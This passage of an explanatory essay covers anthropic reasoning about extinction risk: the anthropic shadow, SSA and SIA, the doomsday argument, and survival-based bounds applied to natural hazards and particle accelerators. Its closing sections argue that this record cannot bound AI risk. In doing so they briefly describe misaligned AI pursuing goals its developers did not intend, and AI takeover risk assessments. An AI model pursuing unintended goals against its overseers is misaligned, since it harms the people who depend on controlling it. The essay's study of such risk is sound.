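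Will Howard raised a related worry in the online discussion of Thomas's paper. In Howard's game, a player dies if a red ball comes out of a jar, so everyone who reaches the final decision has seen no red balls. Howard worried that these players would always judge the jar to be safe, however dangerous it was. But when he simulated the game, he found that ordinary Bayesian updating gave them the best strategy, because more players survive when red balls are rare and Bayes' rule already accounts for this.

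Philosophers have not settled the general question. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, considers the objection that we should take the existence of life as given from the start when we reason. The paper's argument requires rejecting the strongest form of that view.

### Two rules for reasoning about your own existence

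Philosophers have proposed explicit rules for these problems. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in your world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence that favours worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain.

Jessica Taylor applied both rules to the claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence of how dangerous it was. In Taylor's example, there is one inhabited world, and its underlying nuclear risk is equally likely to be high or low. A cold war has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, the chance that it kills everyone is 99% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. A billion people live before the cold war would happen, and another billion live afterward unless everyone has died. You find yourself alive after a cold war.

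- **SSA** starts with a 50% credence that the risk is high. Survival had a 1% chance under high risk and a 90% chance under low risk. In both cases half of all people live after the war, so being one of them favours neither. The odds are 90 to 1 for low risk, and the credence in high risk falls to 1.1%.
- **SIA** gives half the weight to worlds where everyone dies, because they contain half as many people. This reduces the initial credence from 50% to 43.6%. All the worlds where people survive have the same population, so the odds among them are again 90 to 1, and the credence again ends at 1.1%.

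The anthropic shadow would have left the credence at 50%. Neither rule supports it here.

### The doomsday argument

SSA and SIA disagree when the worlds that are still possible have different numbers of people. Suppose that humanity will total either one billion or one trillion people, with equal probability, and that you know you are among the first billion. Under SSA, you are 1,000 times as likely to be among the first billion if only a billion people will ever live, so you should be almost sure that humanity will end early. This is the doomsday argument. Under SIA, the fact that you exist makes the larger population 1,000 times as probable as the smaller one, which cancels the effect and leaves the odds even.

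The doomsday argument is a separate reason for pessimism. It depends on how many people are still to come, and it would apply even if historians had a complete record of past dangers. Someone can accept it and still treat 200,000 years of survival as evidence of a low natural extinction rate.

The two ideas are easy to confuse, as a case from Lukas Finnveden shows. Two planets face the same unknown risk of extinction after the first of two periods, and that risk is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. Each planet has one observer per period while it survives. If you find yourself in the second period, the probability that the risk is 1/2 falls from 50% to 35.7% under SIA, but only to 38.5% under SSA.

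The economist Philip Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument. SSA assigns a higher probability to high risk in the first period, because a larger share of observers live early if the risk is high, and with two planets some of that extra probability remains in the second period. Finnveden found this explanation persuasive. Under both rules, survival is still evidence for the lower risk.

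### When would the shadow be real?

SSA also requires a reference class, the group of observers from which you assume you were randomly picked. The examples so far have included all observers in that class. Crisford found that the shadow returns, but only if the universe contains a very large number of inhabited planets and your reference class is limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history as you.

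With enough planets, someone will reach that point whatever the catastrophe rate is. If you could only have been one of those people, being alive at that point is no evidence about the rate. In the eruption example, only the middle row of the table would then count, and the evidence would favour P = 1/2 by 8 × 10⁵ to 1. If the reference class also includes people who live earlier, being alive late is again evidence of a low rate.

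The first condition may well be true, but the second is hard to justify or even to state. "The same point in history" could mean the same number of years since the planet formed, since life began or since language appeared. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, argued in his book *Anthropic Bias* that scientific conclusions should not depend heavily on the choice of reference class, and rejected the doomsday argument for that reason. Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow also depends too heavily on that choice.

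Recent work on life elsewhere in the universe also counts against such a narrow class. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a method that uses all the evidence a person has while allowing that that evidence could have been different. They find that the choice of reference class does not affect the main conclusions as long as the class is large enough, but the anthropic shadow arises only with a small class.

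Selection does matter when we estimate how hospitable other planets are. The writer Scott Alexander asked why anthropic reasoning can explain our presence on a habitable planet when most planets are barren, but cannot show that we underestimate catastrophes. Trammell replied that observers only find themselves on planets that support life, so Earth's long record would be a poor guide to other planets. It is still good evidence about Earth, and the extinction bound concerns only the dangers here.

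### When should credence match chance?

The comparison with Mars shows that Jack and Jill should agree. To conclude that both should trust the observed frequency, Thomas also needs a principle about chance. If you know that an event has a 50% chance of happening, you should normally be 50% confident that it will, but it is hard to say which cases count as normal.

Suppose a fair coin determined whether the world contains 10 people or 100, and Jacob is one of them either way. He knows the setup, but not how the coin landed or which person he is. If he matches his credence to the chance at this stage, he gives each outcome 50%. He then learns that he is Jacob. The probability of that was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so he should now favour the small world by ten to one. His credence can match the chance before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both. SIA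 makes it match afterwards by favouring the large world ten to one at the start.

Thomas prefers to match credences to chances in ordinary life, when people know who they are, and to accept whatever this implies about the strange earlier state in which they don't. He expects this choice to be controversial. Someone who instead matches them in the earlier state, without assuming SIA, gets a version of the doomsday argument and may think catastrophes are more likely than their observed frequency suggests. But this would apply to Jill as much as to Jack, so it would not show a bias specific to Earth's survivors.

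### Turchin's defence and "anthropic fragility"

Alexey Turchin's *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) defends the anthropic shadow against earlier versions of these criticisms. Turchin concedes that SIA is a strong argument against extreme cases, such as a vacuum collapse every 10,000 years, but thinks it still allows a bias of perhaps a factor of ten.

Dangerous planets may be much more common than safe ones. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and 10 planets are certain to survive, about 100 of the first group and 10 of the second will have observers. An observer is then more likely to be on a dangerous planet, but only because the prior odds favored dangerous planets by 1,000 to 1. Survival lowers those odds to 10 to 1, so it is still evidence against danger by the full factor of 100.

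Turchin also suggests that some dangers may be inseparable from what makes a planet habitable. Impacts, for example, may have formed the Moon, brought water to Earth and cleared the way for mammals. If so, every inhabited planet would face them. This is also a claim about which rates are plausible before considering the evidence.

Another of Turchin's hypotheses would, if true, be a bigger problem for Thomas's argument. Intelligence may be more likely to evolve in unstable conditions, because general adaptability is most useful when the climate keeps changing. If the hazards that help intelligence evolve also cause extinctions, the chance of becoming observers, F(t), would depend on the extinction rate and would no longer drop out of the calculation. The existence of observers would then be some evidence for a higher rate. Turchin doesn't estimate how strong the link might be.

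Turchin replies that the 2019 paper defines an observer too loosely. He argues that only people able to think about the anthropic shadow should count, and since they have existed for about 50 years, there were no early observers. This matters for the 2019 correction, which relied on observers being able to appear early, but not for Thomas's later calculation, where F(t) drops out however long observers take to appear.

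Even with a very strong anthropic shadow, the natural risk over a century would be small. In Turchin's toy example, a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core could explode and sterilise the planet. If such explosions had a half-life of 100 million years, Earth would have had about a 1 in 3.5 × 10¹³ chance of lasting 4.5 billion years. With a half-life of 10 million years, that chance would be about 1 in 10¹³⁵, but the future risk would be only about 1 in 140,000 per century, far below the 1 in 870 bound from the survival record.

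Turchin is more concerned about "anthropic fragility", the possibility that a catastrophe is long overdue and that a small human action could set it off. The main example is runaway global warming. Perhaps Earth's climate has stayed habitable by luck and is closer to a tipping point than its history suggests. If Thomas is right, the shadow gives no special reason to think so, because a long stable history is evidence of stability. But that history is weaker evidence about conditions that have never occurred, such as an unusually rapid rise in carbon dioxide.

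## Why does this record not limit the risk from AI?

The survival record limits the estimated risk only from dangers that earlier humans also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their bound to risks that have stayed constant or declined over the past few hundred thousand years, and they exclude risks caused by humans. They write that surviving for 200,000 years cannot rule out much higher extinction probabilities from nuclear weapons or human-caused climate change. They also warn against dismissing the dangers of future technologies such as biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

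### How a new danger escapes the bound

If the extinction rate has varied, the record limits only its average, and a recent danger barely affects an average over 200,000 years. Suppose nuclear weapons had carried a 1% chance of extinction every year since 1945. Over 81 years those risks add up to 0.81, or about 1 in 250,000 a year when averaged over the whole record. That is well below the bound of 1 in 87,000, even though the risk in each of those 81 years would have been 870 times the bound.

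Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. They take the lower figure and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would kill everyone through nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. The risk of extinction that year would then have been

1/3 × 0.001 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 3,000.

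This is more than four times their loosest bound, 1 in 14,000, and more than 250 times the genus bound of 1 in 870,000.

This result is uncertain because Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement and the 0.1% is an assumption. It also describes one exceptional year. If 1962 had been the only dangerous year since 1945, the average annual risk over the nuclear age would be 1 in 243,000, which is lower than both bounds for *Homo sapiens*. The example shows that a human-made danger could easily exceed the natural ones for a time, but it is not an estimate of today's nuclear risk.

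The bound still gives some information about dangers that are partly natural, whereas AI has no natural level of risk to start from. A country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. Anyone who thinks natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the genus bound is right.

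### Particle accelerators: a human-made risk with a natural bound

The natural record can limit a human-made risk if the same process has long occurred in nature. Physicists have used this argument to show that particle accelerators are safe. Their main worry was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. According to *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), the case that space is unstable in this way depends on extending current physics to energies far beyond those reached in any experiment.

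Hut and Rees replied in *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983) that cosmic rays already produce more violent collisions than any accelerator. Hut writes in *Vacuum Stability* that cosmic rays striking the upper atmosphere reach collision energies about 1,000 times those of the accelerators he considered. He adds that collisions between two of the most energetic cosmic rays are rarer but 100,000 times more energetic than those in the atmosphere, and that many have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. Brookhaven National Laboratory later cited this work in a safety report on its collider.

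The argument depends on a ratio. If nature produces N collisions of a given kind each year, an accelerator produces n, and each is equally likely to cause a disaster, then

accelerator risk = (n / N) × natural risk.

A low natural risk therefore guarantees a low accelerator risk, provided that n is no larger than N.

Ćirković and colleagues objected that the argument infers a low natural risk from the survival of the Earth and Moon. They held that this evidence was worthless because nobody could survive vacuum decay (Q = 0 in their model), and they criticised the safety study for the Large Hadron Collider for the same mistake. If Thomas's case against the anthropic shadow is correct, it also answers this objection.

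Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for a bound that did not depend on Earth's survival. Two other feared accidents were the creation of a microscopic black hole and of a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. They could limit the risk of both by pointing to the other planets, all intact after 4.6 billion years, and to the many stars more than 10 billion years old. They needed a different approach for vacuum decay, because its bubble would reach us at the same moment as the light showing what it had destroyed.

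They used the date of Earth's formation. Let τ be the average time between events that would sterilise a given region of space. A region then has a chance of e^(−t/τ) of lasting until time t after the Big Bang, so the share of observers whose planet formed at time t is proportional to

(rate at which habitable planets formed at time t) × e^(−t/τ).

The time that observers take to evolve drops out, because it has the same effect whatever the formation date. If τ is short, almost all observers live on planets that formed early. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late. Using a model of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out values of τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. They rounded the second result to at most one sterilising event per billion years. The Brookhaven report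 had estimated that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator, so the annual risk from accelerators is at most

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

Thomas thinks the true limit is tighter. He objects, as he does to the 2019 correction, that the calculation takes the existence of observers for granted. With all the evidence included, the likelihood is e^(−13.7/τ), where 13.7 billion years is the time since the Big Bang. This raises the 95% limit on τ from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years. By the same formula, the 99.9% limit would be about 2 billion years, which would halve the upper limit on the accelerator risk.

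A more recent argument does not use our survival as evidence. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that triggering the decay would take roughly 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons. A high-energy collision is so unlikely to produce them that the risk is comparable to that of space decaying without a trigger.

None of this carries over to AI, because humans have not lived with advanced AI systems for the past 200,000 years. In the formula above, N would be zero. Tegmark and Bostrom themselves exclude disasters that become possible only with a new technology. Their list of hazards does include a hostile race of space-colonising robots, but these would come from elsewhere and could have arrived at any time in Earth's history, unlike a machine that people build.

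### The record since the technology appeared

The formula for the bound, μ = ln(1/L) / t, still works for a new danger if t is the time since that danger appeared. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. For AI, a convenient starting point is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which gives four years. The table uses a relative likelihood of 0.1 throughout.

| Danger | Record | Rates excluded | Chance of extinction within a century at that rate |
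|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 200,000 years | Above 0.0012% a year | 0.12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 years | Above 2.8% a year | 94% |
| AI since late 2022 | 4 years | Above 0.58 a year | Almost 100% |

(A rate of 0.58 a year means a 44% chance of extinction each year. The two numbers differ because a rate is close to a yearly probability only when it is small.)

The record for AI therefore rules out almost no level of risk. Lowering the limit to 0.1% a year would take about 2,300 years of survival.

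The fact that this record doesn't limit the risk from AI is not evidence that the risk is high. Humanity would have a 96% chance of surviving four years if the risk were 1% a year, and an almost 100% chance if it were one in a million a year. Having survived four years therefore gives us hardly any reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

Even these weak limits assume a constant rate, and AI systems have changed quickly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models of summer 2025 would contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They judged this risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but said the evidence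 might still support the lower rating. METR, an independent evaluator, examined that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

If that is right, the years since 2022 tested weaker systems than the ones people worry about. Suppose the extinction rate had doubled every year as systems improved. Most of the four-year total would then come from the latest year, and the record would rule out only current rates above 1.2 a year, where 1.2 corresponds to a 71% chance of extinction within twelve months.

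### Karlin's forecast from the anthropic shadow

Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, instead uses anthropic reasoning to argue that we probably live in a world that survives advanced AI. The argument uses a variant of SSA in which you reason as if your present moment of experience were picked at random from all such moments, including future ones. Futures in which humanity or its successors survive would contain vastly more of these moments, and might include memories or simulations of people living today.

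Anyone who also believes that AGI is close, dangerous and hard to align should then expect something to delay it. Karlin suggests the delay could come from a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or from a bioterrorist attack linked to AI that turns the public against the technology. Karlin guesses that a conventional war might delay AGI by five years and a nuclear war by several decades.

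Karlin admits that the sampling rule may be false, and that the forecast fails if AGI turns out to be safe or far away. A bigger difficulty is the doomsday argument, which uses the same kind of sampling to reach the opposite conclusion, that humanity will probably end early. The forecast can overcome this objection only if simulations of our own period make up a large share of all experience in the surviving worlds, and nobody knows whether they would.

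Readers on LessWrong raised other objections. One, called Ape in the coat, compared the idea to a psychic power that protects civilisation from extinction, and argued that a theory implying such a power is very probably wrong. Turchin, who is more sympathetic to the anthropic shadow, replied that a five-year delay would add too few observers to matter. He estimated that the delay would have to last about 1,000 years at roughly the present level of civilisation.

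### Which comparison class fits AI?

Forecasters can still look for a base rate without a bound, but they disagree about where to find one. One option is to start with a low estimate, because extinction is rare, and require strong evidence before raising it much. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

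The institute later asked a smaller group of sceptical and concerned participants to discuss their differences at length, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the concerned group with 20%. (An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.) The groups disagreed partly about the burden of proof, since the sceptics regarded the claim that humanity would end as extraordinary.

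A low base rate is a reasonable starting point, but its comparison class contains no AI. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compared several other classes and found very different rates over fifty years.

| Comparison class | What the rate measures | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Human extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |
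| Arrival of a more capable species | Extinction of other species | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| AI systems so far | An incident that kills everyone | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2.3% | 59% |

The second row includes the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their habitats. Those extinctions illustrate the worry that a more capable newcomer may destroy others while pursuing its own ends, but their biological causes may not apply to AI. The asteroids in the first row are a poor comparison because they have no goals, while an AI system might act deliberately and adapt to human resistance.

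The estimated risk from a new invention depends heavily on how a forecaster counts past inventions. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate depends partly on a prior. Under Freitas-Groff's prior, after n inventions that did not cause extinction, the next one has a 0.5 / (n + 1) chance of causing it. A list of 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%, but grouping them into seven broad categories gives about 6%.

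Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and arrived at starting probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction from AGI by 2070. Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a reference class (the forecasters' term for a comparison class) that suits its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the method at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. A high estimate, for example, depends largely on the comparison with humans and other animals.

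Historical disasters are another candidate. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that a disaster killing 10% of the population happens about once in five centuries, and that the frequency of disasters is inversely proportional to their death rate. Extending this pattern to a death rate of 100% would imply one extinction every 5,000 years. At that rate, humans would have had only about a 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷ chance of surviving for 200,000 years, so the pattern cannot have extended to extinction throughout the human past. However, the survival record cannot exclude such a rate for the present century.

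Toby Ord, who helped derive the 2019 bound, estimated natural risk and AI risk separately in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, relying largely on the survival record. For AI that is not aligned with human values, the estimate was 1 in 10, a thousand times higher. The AI figure is Ord's personal judgement, meant to indicate the right order of magnitude. A reader can consistently accept the first estimate and reject the second.

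The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any comparison class is good enough. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that insurers can predict car accidents because past accidents resemble future ones, whereas extinction caused by AI would be unlike anything before it. They accept that every event is new to some degree, so they disagree with Freitas-Groff about how much similarity a useful forecast needs. Their argument applies equally to confident low and high estimates. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, similarly concludes that anthropogenic risks in general are far more uncertain than natural ones, and that it remains unclear how plausible many of them are as causes of extinction.
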